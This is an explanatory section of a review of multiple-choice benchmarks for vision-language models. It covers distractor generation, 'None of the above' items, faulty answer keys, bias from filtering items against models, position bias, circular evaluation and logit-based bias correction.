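The effect of adding options depends heavily on what the options are. Going from 4 to 100 options lowered A.X-4.0's score by less than two points in the easy pool and by 29 points in the full pool. The ranking of models also changed far more than chance would explain. In the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think was about five points ahead of A.X-4.0 with 4 options and 36 points behind with 100.

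More distractors can lower a corrected score even if they are no more tempting than the old ones, because each gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If every distractor independently had a 5% chance of looking worse to the model than the real error, accuracy would be 86% with three distractors, 63% with nine and under 1% with 99. The actual declines were smaller, probably because the mistakes were concentrated on certain sentences.

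Adding options also makes the prompt longer, so Lee and Son separated the two effects by padding short lists with extra text and comparing prompts of equal length. They concluded that the main difficulty was choosing among the candidates. Some models also stopped comparing the candidates properly. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the real error appeared there.

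The experiment covered only thirty errors in one language, and the results varied much more between errors than between repeated trials. It still shows that four options can hide large differences between models.

### "None of the above"

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) also makes items harder, but keeps the number of options the same. It removes one option at random from each item in six text benchmarks and adds "None of the above" at the end. In a four-option item, this removes the correct option a quarter of the time, which makes "None of the above" correct. A model that always chose it would score 25%, so chance accuracy stays the same and none of the drop in scores comes from lower odds of guessing correctly.

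Eighteen models averaged 70.8% on the original items and 58.5% on the new ones. Individual drops ranged from 7 to 20 points. Qwen2.5-7B trailed the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by two points on the original items and by twelve on the new ones. The drop persisted with step-by-step reasoning, averaging 5.2 points on three related benchmarks, compared with 5.6 points without such reasoning.

A model can answer an ordinary item by picking the least bad option, but here it also has to determine whether that option is good enough. In the copper-bar item, a model that had calculated 38 mm could not safely choose the nearest value, because the correct value might not be among the options.

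The method fails when the correct option is only the best of several acceptable ones. Elhady and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which definition "best describes media convergence". If the best definition is removed, the second-best becomes the right choice and "None of the above" is wrong. They trained a classifier to find such items and left them unchanged. Such items made up about 20% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and of two benchmarks derived from it. The MMMU-Pro item about shrinking circles has the same form.

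### Different option sets and several correct answers

For *DARE*, Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2024) collected up to four correct and four wrong answers to each question about a photograph. From these they made three sets of four options, each with one correct option. In the counting questions, the correct number stays the same across the sets and only its wording changes, for example from "3" to "there are 3". In other questions, the correct option may describe a different fact about the picture.

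A model earned credit only if it answered all three versions correctly. Under this rule, accuracy fell by up to 34.2 points. On the counting questions, the largest fall was 33.6 points, for LLaVA-1.6, from 45.2% on single questions to 11.6%. As with TemporalBench's all-or-nothing scoring, much of the fall comes from the rule itself, since three independent answers, each with a 45.2% chance of being right, would all be right only 9% of the time. But a model that had counted the objects should not give nearly independent answers when only the wording changes. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more consistent on the same questions, getting all three right 36.4% of the time, compared with the 19% expected from independent answers.

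Sterz and colleagues also made questions with zero to four correct options and did not tell the models how many were correct. This format was harder even when exactly one option was correct. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 71.6% on ordinary questions about the order and position of objects, and 50.0% on one-answer questions in the new format. It had to judge all four options instead of stopping at the most likely one.

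LLaVA-1.6 almost always marked exactly one option. On counting, it scored 29.3% when one option was correct and no more than 2.6% for any other number of correct options.

Averages are misleading in this format because a model that marked nothing on any item would score about 20%. When Idefics2 had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, it scored 100% on the items with no correct option and 0% on all the others, apparently because the scoring program couldn't read its answers and treated them as blank. Sterz and colleagues therefore report a separate score for each number of correct options.

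### MMMU-Pro in late 2026

The models in the MMMU-Pro paper date from 2024. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, which uses the four-option version, on 1 September 2026 with 90.6%, or 87.5% after correction for chance. The top twelve models were within three points of one another, and each score had a standard deviation of about one point. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 62.2% and 64.0% on the leaderboard, close to the 64.7% in the paper.

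Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists similar scores for newer models, with 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon and 88% for Gemini 4 Argon. The page does not state the number of options. MMMU-Pro can still distinguish a leading model from a weak one, but it gives little indication of which leading model is best.

The ten-option versions leave somewhat more room for scores to rise. LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro* page quotes developers' overall scores, which average the results from the ordinary ten-option version and the version with the question inside the image.

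| Model | Four options, Vals AI | Overall score, developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.0% | 78.4% |

The overall scores are six or seven points lower. Fewer lucky guesses explain only about two of these points, because models this accurate seldom need to guess. The rest could come from having to read the question from a picture, more plausible wrong options, faulty items, and differences in how the two organisations ran the tests. Both columns are called MMMU-Pro, so a reader who compared a developer's 83% for one model with the Vals AI leaderboard's 88% for another could easily rank the two models wrongly.

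Some newer visual tests have much lower top scores. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can use code and image-inspection tools. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%. Scores are lower partly because a model must solve a task correctly in all three attempts to get credit. The top two models were still close, with 103 and 101 of the 161 tasks.

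## VMCBench: distractors written by language models

GPT-4o wrote the extra options for MMMU-Pro, and people then checked every item. Zhang and colleagues automated much of the checking too. Their system, AutoConverter, uses GPT-4o to write, criticise and screen distractors. They used it to turn questions from 20 existing image datasets into VMCBench, a benchmark of 9,018 four-option items. Twelve of the datasets had open questions. The other eight were already multiple-choice, and AutoConverter made their distractors harder.

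### Why convert open questions

The official scoring program for VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, compares the words of a model's answer with the key. It gave GPT-4o 32%, but the score rose to 88% after people corrected the marking. For example, the program had given no credit for "Two sinks" because the key was "2". Its ranking of twelve models was almost unrelated to that of a GPT-4o judge that agreed closely with human marking (the rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order).

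A language model marks such answers more sensibly, but its marks depend on its version. The 6% shift mentioned earlier occurred on MM-Vet, whose answers average 63 words, when the researchers switched versions of GPT-4o. The newer version tended to give full marks to nearly correct answers that the older one had given 0.9. Both versions ranked the twelve models in the same order, so the shift matters when comparing scores from different dates, but much less when the same judge marks all the models.

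Converting the questions to four options mostly preserved the judge's ranking of the models. The correlation between the models' four-option accuracy and the judge's marks for their free answers was 0.85 on VQAv2 and 0.97 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, it was only 0.71.

### How AutoConverter writes an item

Each part of AutoConverter is GPT-4o with different instructions.

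1. Five proposers receive the image, the question and the correct option. Each writes distractors that could result from one kind of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or a bias in the question.
2. A reviewer criticises every distractor, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three most difficult distractors.
4. A judge compares them with the correct option and rates the item from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 means high confidence that only one option is correct.
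5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors using the judge's comments. This can happen up to three times.

Unlike the writer in GroundAttack, which worked from a description, the proposers see the image.

In one published geometry example, the problem is to find the radius of a circle with diameter AB, given another point C on the circle that is 8 inches from A and 15 inches from B. The angle at C is a right angle, so AB is √(8² + 15²) = 17 inches and the radius is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter's distractors are 23 (from adding the two given lengths), 17 (from forgetting to halve the diameter) and 9.5 (from halving it incorrectly).

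These distractors catch models that make those mistakes, but a rough estimate eliminates two of them. The diameter must be shorter than the other two sides combined, which total 23 inches, so the radius must be below 11.5, leaving only 8.5 and 9.5. The same estimate eliminates only 17 from the original distractors of 7.5, 8 and 17.

### A lower score with worse distractors

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoConverter on MMMU questions with four small models. The table gives the judge's average rating and the models' average accuracy.

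| Distractors | Judge's rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| written by people | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| written by GPT-4o from one simple instruction | 4.59 | 46.0% |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 4.64 | 42.7% |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 4.28 | 37.8% |
| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |

The simple instruction was only to write three distractors, and it produced items that were clearly easier than the human ones. Each proposer seems to make the items harder, since leaving any one out raised accuracy to between 42.7% and 44.2%.

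AutoConverter's 1.1-point advantage over the human writers is less convincing. It comes entirely from PaliGemma-3B, which scored 5.6 points lower on AutoConverter's items than on the human writers' items. The other three models scored about half a point higher on average.

Models score lowest on the version without the refiner, which also has the lowest rating. Anyone who judged distractors by difficulty alone would still choose this version. More of its distractors are probably invalid, though the refiner may also make some valid distractors easier to rule out by moving them further from the correct option. Harder items and faulty items both lower accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

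The refiner works from comments by the same judge that gives the rating, so the rating is not independent evidence either. Interpreting the ratings requires a human check.

### How many items are faulty

Six doctoral students checked all converted items rated 1 to 4 and 1,101 of those rated 5. The last column of the table is the number of items multiplied by the share that failed the check.

| Judge's rating | Items | Valid | Estimated faulty items |
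|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% | 50 |
| 2 | 162 | 51% | 79 |
| 3 | 399 | 63% | 148 |
| 4 | 635 | 84% | 102 |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% | 408 |

The judge is useful, but about half of the items it rated worst were fine. Only 5% of the items it rated best were faulty, but that group is so large that it contains more than half of all the faulty items.

Zhang and colleagues removed every fault the students found, but that leaves 7,050 top-rated items that nobody checked. If 5% of these are faulty, VMCBench still contains about 350 faulty items, or 3.9% of the total.

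The paper also gives an error rate of 3%, but only for top-rated items from MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, while the 5% covers all 20 datasets. Across the whole check, 59% of the errors came from incorrect answer labels in the original datasets, not from the new distractors. The video benchmark LVBench also has incorrect answer labels.

Faulty items limit the expected score of even a perfect model. If the answer key is wrong, the model gets no credit. If two options are correct and the key accepts only one, the model picks the accepted one about half the time. If a share f of the items is faulty, a perfect model's expected accuracy therefore lies between 1 − f and 1 − f/2. For VMCBench, that is between 96% and 98%. For a benchmark made only of items rated 3, it would be between 63% and 82%.

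Faulty items could account for a larger share of errors as models improve. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model in the paper's results table, scored 85.0%, so faulty items could explain at most about a quarter of its errors. They could explain up to two-thirds of the errors of a model that scored 94%. Human experts scored 91.7%, and about a quarter of their errors were on ambiguous or unanswerable items.

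The human check also allows a rough estimate of how many more items are faulty without the refiner. The share of valid items falls by 32 percentage points between ratings of 5 and 3, or 16 per rating point. The average rating is 0.41 lower without the refiner, which suggests about 7 more faulty items per 100. If a second correct option halves the models' usual accuracy on those items, the overall score falls by about 1.3 points, nearly half of the 2.9-point drop in accuracy without the refiner.

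### Length, detail and phrasing

A distractor can be wrong and plausible but still look different from the correct option. In one MMMU item, the model must complete the sentence "The painting focuses on the", and the correct option is "idea of Manifest Destiny". One of AutoConverter's distractors is "focus on the sublime in nature". It repeats the verb and makes a clumsy sentence, so a model could reject it without seeing the painting. A generator that also orders the options can add another cue by putting the correct one in a particular position too often.

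In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) measured cues of this kind while building a benchmark of surgical videos. The correct options come from surgeons' narration of the operations. A language model wrote the first set of distractors, which were usually shorter and vaguer than the correct options. A surgeon describing a real operation mentions details that a model writing from general knowledge leaves out. Distractors from a single model also share its vocabulary and sentence patterns, which another model can learn to recognise.

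The researchers gave the generators up to 100 correct answers to other questions as style examples, favoring those that involved similar operations, to make the distractors longer and more specific. They also had three language models write six distractors each and drew the final set at random from all 18 to make the phrasing less uniform.

They then ran blind tests with Qwen3-VL-8B, both as released and after fine-tuning on the questions and options without the videos. The table gives the results with three distractors, where chance is 25%.

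| Source of the distractors | As released | After blind fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| first version | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B with style examples | 40.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with style examples | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| three generators with style examples | 40.1% | 78.9% |

The full method cut the released model's chance-corrected score from 44% to 20%. Most of this drop came from better generators and the style examples. Mixing three generators added little, since Llama-3.1-70B alone was within a point of the mixture.

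The method did little to stop the fine-tuned model from answering without the video. The model still chose correctly on 78.9% of the items, only about three points less than with the first distractors. Style examples even made Llama's distractors slightly easier to recognise after training. Perhaps the examples helped match length and detail but not subtler habits of phrasing.

Correct answers to other questions were the hardest distractors for the fine-tuned model. They come from the same narrations as the correct option, so they show no sign of a different writer. Chao and colleagues recommended this neutrality for Visual7W. But these distractors often don't suit the question, which probably explains why the released model still scored 55.6%.

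SUREON's final items have six distractors each. This lowered the released model's blind accuracy to 27.7%, but it also lowered chance accuracy to 14.3%. After correcting for chance, the score dropped only from 20% to 16%.

### Filtering against a guesser

Perez and colleagues therefore removed items as well. Several versions of Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question five times without the video, and an item stayed only if no version was right three or more times. This removed 62% of the eligible training items. Asking five times reduces the effect of a single lucky answer, but a model with an arbitrary, stable preference gives the same answer every time. Such a model would be right by luck on 14% of seven-option items, and the filter would discard those items too.

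The filter did make the data more useful for training. The researchers trained a surgical model on each version of the items and tested it on SUREON. Giving the model the video raised its score by 8.7 points after training on the first distractors, 16.8 points after training on the improved ones, and 29.1 points after training on the filtered set, even though that set was less than half the size.

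For the validation items, which supplied the final benchmark, the researchers also trained a stronger blind guesser. They drew different distractor sets for each item until the guesser failed, up to a maximum of 32 sets. Blind accuracy fell from 36.5% to 21.4% for a Qwen3 model trained on SUREON, and from 23.2% to 22.9% for Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in the selection.

Perez and colleagues take Gemma's low scores as evidence that the items are hard for other models as well as Qwen. That is reasonable, but Gemma's score was already low before the new distractor sets were introduced, and it hardly changed afterward. The new sets removed cues that Qwen had learned, along with some of its lucky guesses.

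Drawing new sets of distractors until a model fails can also select invalid ones, because a guessing model is more likely to fail when a second option is also correct. Six surgeons reviewed 602 of the resulting items and approved 340. They gave a reason for 178 of the rejections, and 22.5% of those reasons were ambiguity or more than one correct option. When two surgeons reviewed the same 74 items, they agreed on 70% of them. Reviewers who approved items at random at the overall rate would agree on about 51%, so some doubtful items probably remain.

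On the finished benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.2% with the video and 31.8% without it, and GPT-5.1 scored 46.8% and 25.8%. Chance is about 15%, so both models scored well above chance even without the video. Surgeons scored 64.9% overall, with 96.5% on general descriptions of an action but only 35.1% on questions about its purpose. The researchers suggest that purpose is hard to infer from a short clip, but debatable distractors would also lower the score.

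### Distractors from models' own mistakes

A benchmark designer can collect real mistakes to use as wrong answers instead of asking a language model to invent mistakes. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,077 questions about figures from cell biology papers. Each question has six options, so chance accuracy is 16.7%.

Three models first answered every question freely, twelve times each. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 2 or lower. Another model rewrote the mistakes in the style of the correct option, and a reviewer chose five. Three cell biologists then checked the items independently, and only the 77% that all three approved entered the benchmark.

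On a sample of 300 items, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them. After correction for chance, these scores are 49% and 22%, so the model kept more than two-fifths of its above-chance score without the images. Its training may have covered the biology or included the papers, which date from 2011 to 2017. The options also contain cues to the correct answer.

One item shows how collected mistakes can create such a cue. In the experiment, a receptor protein gradually disappears from cells while a drug prevents them from making more. The question is how the loss would compare without the drug. The correct option predicts a smaller loss, because new protein would replace some of the old. All five distractors predict a larger loss, each with a slightly different explanation, so the correct option stands out.

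Qwen3-VL-8B may have used this cue. It predicted a larger loss in its free answer but chose the correct option when given the list. Li and colleagues required the five distractors to represent different errors, but their method also favoured mistakes that several models shared. These two aims conflict when most models go wrong in the same direction.

The length rule may also leave a cue. It allowed a distractor to be up to 5% shorter or 25% longer than the correct option. If lengths were spread evenly over that range, the correct option would be the shortest of the six in about 40% of items. Scoring a program that always picks the shortest option would test whether this happens in the real benchmark.

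### Do real mistakes make harder distractors?

Li and colleagues tested this by having one model, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, write two new sets of distractors for the 300 items. The model received each item's figure, question, answer and background text for both sets, and for one set it also received the collected mistakes.

| Distractors | GPT-5.6-sol | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| new, written directly | 93.7% | 94.0% |
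| new, based on collected mistakes | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| in the released benchmark | 57.3% | 48.3% |

The collected mistakes lowered accuracy by only three or four points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The released distractors lowered it by more than 30 additional points. The researchers attribute this larger drop to repeated rewriting, screening and the human check, but they did not test those steps separately.

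Faulty items could be part of the explanation. Three other biologists answered the same 300 items with the figures and scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%. The second and third gave the same answer on 249 of the 283 items that all three completed. The second was right on only 214 items, so on at least 35 items these two chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Either the distractors misled both experts in the same way, or some of those answers are defensible.

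### Bias against the models that supplied the mistakes

Suppose two models can each answer half the questions in a six-option test correctly without guessing. The first model's mistakes were used as distractors, so on the remaining questions it finds its own wrong answer among the options and chooses it. It scores 50%. The second model makes different mistakes that aren't among the options, so it guesses at random and scores about 58%. With four options, the second model would score 62.5%.

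Li and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this bias because they scored none of the three models that supplied the mistakes. A model that tends to make similar mistakes could still be at a disadvantage. ConMe did score the models it had used as a filter, which put those models at a clear disadvantage.

Broader evidence that this kind of selection changes rankings comes from text-only models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with an algorithm that removes items that are easy for a chosen model. They did this with each of 18 models in turn, and each time ranked all 18 on the remaining items.

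Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder items, but the models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter. A model did especially badly when it was built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

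Part of the reordering may be noise, because a few items can change a model's rank when all the scores are close to chance and within ten points of one another. On the two multiple-choice test sets, scores stayed further above chance and strong models still tended to beat weak ones, though their exact order varied. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, so selecting items that models get wrong also selects items with doubtful answer keys.

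The evidence for image benchmarks is more reassuring but less direct. Zhang and colleagues built separate versions of their items with distractors written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rankings of 18 models on the different versions had an average correlation of 0.90. They concluded that the choice of writer introduces no significant bias. But because the 18 models differ so much in ability, one of them could lose a few points to the choice of writer even with a correlation that high. These writers also invented mistakes instead of collecting them.

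On OmniVCBench, eleven models ranked in nearly the same order by multiple-choice accuracy as by free answers, with a correlation of 0.96. Much of this agreement comes from the large gap between the four proprietary models and the smaller open ones. Among the proprietary models, scores in the two formats were only weakly related. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.6-luna by 49.4% to 43.7% on multiple choice, but its free answers scored 2.68 out of 5, below GPT-5.6-luna's 3.16.

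That difference could come from the distractors, the format or the judge that marked the free-form answers. To isolate the effect of the distractors, researchers would have to write several sets of them for the same questions, basing each set on a different model's mistakes, and score every model on every set.

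## MMBench: the position of the correct answer

The order of the four options can change a model's score, even when the options themselves are sound. This happens when the benchmark's answer key is uneven, with A correct more often than D, for example, and the model has position bias, a tendency to choose certain letters or positions.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the items and outputs "A" on the rest. If A is correct on a quarter of those, the model scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%, the same as if it had guessed evenly among the four options. If A is correct on 40% of them, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76%, which is six points higher only because of the answer key.

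Spreading the correct options evenly over A to D (answer-position balance) removes this average gain, because each letter is then correct equally often. But the bias still affects individual items. With a balanced key, the model is right on 100% of the items where A is correct and 60% of the others, so it averages 70%. In a category where A is correct on half the items, it would score 80%.

Balancing the position of the correct answer also can't recover the items a model gets wrong because of its bias. If the model could get half of its uncertain items right from a faint impression of the image, it would score 80% overall, but it scores 70% because it answers "A" on those items instead.

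The most-frequent-letter baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most common correct letter, is a simple check for imbalance in the answer key. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, this baseline is 27.8%, compared with 24.9% for random choice. The imbalance is a minor fault, because a model that could answer 60% of the questions and chose that letter for the rest would score only about 1.2 points higher than if it guessed the rest at random.

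The position of the correct answer can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) tested Video-LLaVA on four-option video questions, placing every correct option first, then every one second, and so on. Accuracy was 20% when the correct option came first, 78% when second, 19% when third and 11% when fourth. The average is 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model would have looked competent on a benchmark with most of its correct answers in second place.

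### One question, four rotations

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of image questions with two to four options each. The revised version has 3,217 questions in 20 categories, such as reading text and comparing objects. To account for the position of the correct answer, MMBench uses circular evaluation. A model answers each question once per option, with the options moved round by one place each time, and earns credit only if it chooses the correct option every time.

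In an example from MMBench, the question is how many apples are in a picture, and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correct answer, 4, starts at A, then moves to D, C and B. The model chooses it in three of the four rotations but not when it is at C, so it gets no credit. In practice, the program can stop at the first wrong answer, which saves some computation.

The table shows what this does to a four-option item that the model can't answer outright.

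| What the model does | Ordinary accuracy | Chance of passing all four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| guesses evenly each time | 25% | (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or 0.4% |
| rules out two options and guesses between the others | 50% | (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.3% |
| always gives the same letter | 25% | 0 |
| picks one option at random and sticks to it | 25% | 25% |

A model that always gives the same letter fails, because the correct option is at that letter in only one of the four rotations. Circular evaluation penalises answers that depend on the order of the options, but the last row shows that a model can still pass all four rotations with a lucky choice based on an option's wording.

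The pass rates also depend on the number of options. A uniform guesser passes a three-option item 1 time in 27 and a two-option item 1 time in 4, so guessing still contributes to circular scores on sets that mix items with different numbers of options.

Circular scoring makes a blind test harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 2.9% on MMBench's test items without the images, which Liu and colleagues describe as random-level accuracy. But a model that could rule out two of the four options on every item without the image, and guessed between the other two, would score about 6% under circular scoring and 50% under ordinary scoring. Ordinary scoring therefore better measures how well a model can answer from the text alone.

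### How far the scores fell

The results below come from the April 2024 revision of the paper and cover models from 2023 and early 2024. The middle column is ordinary accuracy corrected for 25% chance. The correction is approximate because some items have fewer than four options, so the proper correction would be somewhat larger.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected for chance | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
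| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 80% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 80% | 74.3% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 78% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 68% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7% | 65% | 62.5% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 56.8% | 42% | 32.7% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 16% | 2.6% |

For InternLM-XComposer2 and the larger LLaVA model, circular scoring gives almost the same result as the ordinary correction for guessing. This doesn't rule out position bias, because a model that knows 60% of the answers and says "A" for the rest would score 60% under either method.

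A circular score well below the corrected one means the model often chose the correct option in one order and missed it in another. Partial knowledge, position bias and random variation between runs can all cause this. OpenFlamingo v2 lost nearly all of its score, so hardly any of its correct answers stayed correct when the options were reordered.

Liu and colleagues argue that circular scoring shows the differences between models more clearly. The larger LLaVA model leads the smaller one by 2.1 points under ordinary scoring and 4.7 under circular scoring. Part of the increase is a change of scale, since correcting the ordinary scores for chance alone widens the lead to 2.8 points.

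The order of the models changes too. GPT-4v is 1.3 points ahead of InternLM-XComposer2 under ordinary scoring and 4.8 points behind under circular scoring. Refusals explain some of this, because one refusal fails the whole item. GPT-4v declined 1.8% of requests, mostly ones to identify celebrities. Counting every refused question as correct would raise its circular score on the test items by only 1.9 points.

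### Ordinary, soft and hard scoring

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of scoring the same models. In ordinary scoring, the model answers each question once. In soft circular scoring, it answers each question in every rotation of the options, and its score is the share of correct answers. Hard circular scoring is MMBench's rule. The table shows results for two of the paper's three benchmarks. Every MMSI question has four options, while the number of options in SITE varies.

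| Model | MMSI ordinary | MMSI soft | MMSI hard | SITE ordinary | SITE soft | SITE hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 31.3% | 29.2% | 9.8% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.1% | 32.2% | 13.8% | 75.9% | 69.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.9% | 41.4% | 26.1% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 72.4% |

On MMSI, soft scores are within about two points of the ordinary scores, but hard scores are far lower. Most of that drop could come from losing credit for lucky guesses. After correction for chance, the ordinary scores are 8%, 11% and 22%, slightly below the hard scores.

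The SITE results are harder to interpret. GPT-5-nano scores 9.5 points lower with soft scoring than with ordinary scoring, even though a single mistake doesn't make the whole item wrong under soft scoring. The model may have done better with the original order of the options. Soft scoring also counts every rotation as a separate question, which gives more weight to items with more options.

The three models rank in the same order under all three methods and on all three benchmarks. Cai, Wang and colleagues concluded that ordinary scoring is enough for a fair comparison and used it for most of their results, since rotation multiplies the computation required. Their evidence is weak because it comes from three sizes of one model that differ clearly in ability. In MMBench, models from different developers with nearly equal scores did change rank.

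### Similar distractors bring out the bias

A preference for a letter can affect a model's answer only when the model is uncertain, so harder distractors should make position bias more visible. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* with photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, food and wild species. For each photograph, the model had to choose the matching description from four options.

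Each class, such as a species of blackbird, has an easy, a medium and a hard item with the same correct description. The easy distractors describe unrelated things, such as vehicles or food. The medium ones come from the same domain, and the hard ones are the descriptions most similar to the correct one, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. Each item has one version with the class names in the options and one without, which makes 63,894 items for 10,649 classes. The correct options are spread evenly over the four letters.

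To tell whether a model prefers a letter or a position, the researchers also printed the list of options in reverse, from D to A. A model that prefers the letter A will still choose A when it comes last, while one that prefers the first position will switch to D. The table gives accuracy on the bird items without class names, first with the usual list and then with the reversed one.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
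|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.4% / 99.0% | 64.9% / 63.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100.0% / 100.0% | 98.7% / 99.1% | 62.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 88.6% | 61.8% / 46.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 100.0% / 94.7% | 91.8% / 82.8% | 37.5% / 34.7% |

The choice of distractors affects accuracy more than the order of the options does. With the usual list of options, every model scores 100% on the easy items and 65% or less on the hard ones.

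Average accuracy is a poor measure of position bias, as LLaVA's results show. On the hard items, LLaVA chose A up to almost three times as often as A was correct, whether the options were in their original or reversed order. Yet reversing them lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 points, because each letter is correct about equally often. InternVL2.5-8B showed a milder preference for A, also mainly on hard items.

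The smaller Qwen model's results are harder to interpret. On hard items it favoured D when D was listed first, which suggests a preference for the first position. But the paper is inconsistent about which option the model favoured in the usual order, with A given in a figure caption and C in the text.

This model also lost accuracy on easy items, where it should not have been unsure. Its accuracy on the easy dog items without breed names fell from 100% to 70.3%. The reversed list tests more than position, because a list running from D to A is unusual and the model may have matched letters to the wrong descriptions.

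Labeling the options with numbers instead of letters did not remove the bias. LLaVA now preferred "1", as it had preferred "A", and its accuracy on the hard bird items fell from 37.5% to 27.0%. The larger Qwen model scored almost the same on these items with numbers as with letters.

### Subtracting the preference

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. It estimates how strongly a model favours each letter and subtracts that preference from the letter's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

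1. Give the model several prompts with no meaningful content and average the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D.
2. Do the same with a random tenth of the real items.
3. Subtract the mean from each set of four averages, so that a letter with no advantage gets zero. The average of the two sets is the bias vector B.
4. For each item, replace the logits L with L − αB, where α = 1 / (1 + exp(c − 2)) and c is the highest logit minus the mean of all four.

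The value c measures confidence. When c is 2, α is 0.5, and when c is 6, α is 0.02, so the correction barely changes confident answers.

Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 70% and the other letters 10% each. The bias vector is then +0.45 for A and −0.15 for the rest. On one item, the logits are 3.5 for A, 3.3 for B, −0.3 for C and −0.5 for D. Their mean is 1.5, so c is 2 and α is 0.5. The correction lowers A to 3.275 and raises B to 3.375, and the model's answer changes from A to B.

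The correction helped LLaVA most on medium items, with gains of 1.7 to 21.3 points, compared with 0 to 6.5 points on hard items. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because removing a model's preference for A helps when the model has at least a slight ability to identify the correct answer. Otherwise, the correction only replaces one guess with another. The larger Qwen model, which had little bias to remove, changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points.

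The second step works only if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions. If A were correct on 40% of the sampled items, a model that answered them all correctly would also favour A, and the correction would treat some of those correct choices as bias. The method also needs access to the logits, which many commercial models don't provide. A leaderboard that applied it would rank corrected models, so the method suits developers better than benchmark designers.

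### The correct answer at A, B, C or D throughout

A more direct method is to put every correct answer at one letter, run the whole benchmark, and repeat this for the other three letters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did this with MMLU's text-only exam questions. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letters. These models ran without an extended thinking mode.

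| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer | Step-by-step answer, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Given five worked examples, the smallest model lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can add bias because their correct answers may be unevenly spread across the letters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models.

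With thinking mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored nearly the same whichever of the four letters marked the correct answer. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy already varied little without thinking mode. The conclusion that thinking models are almost immune to the position of the correct answer is therefore based mainly on one model.

Larger models are not always less sensitive to the position of the correct answer. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap on Chinese questions, larger than the smallest model's. Benchmarks in other languages need separate checks for this effect.

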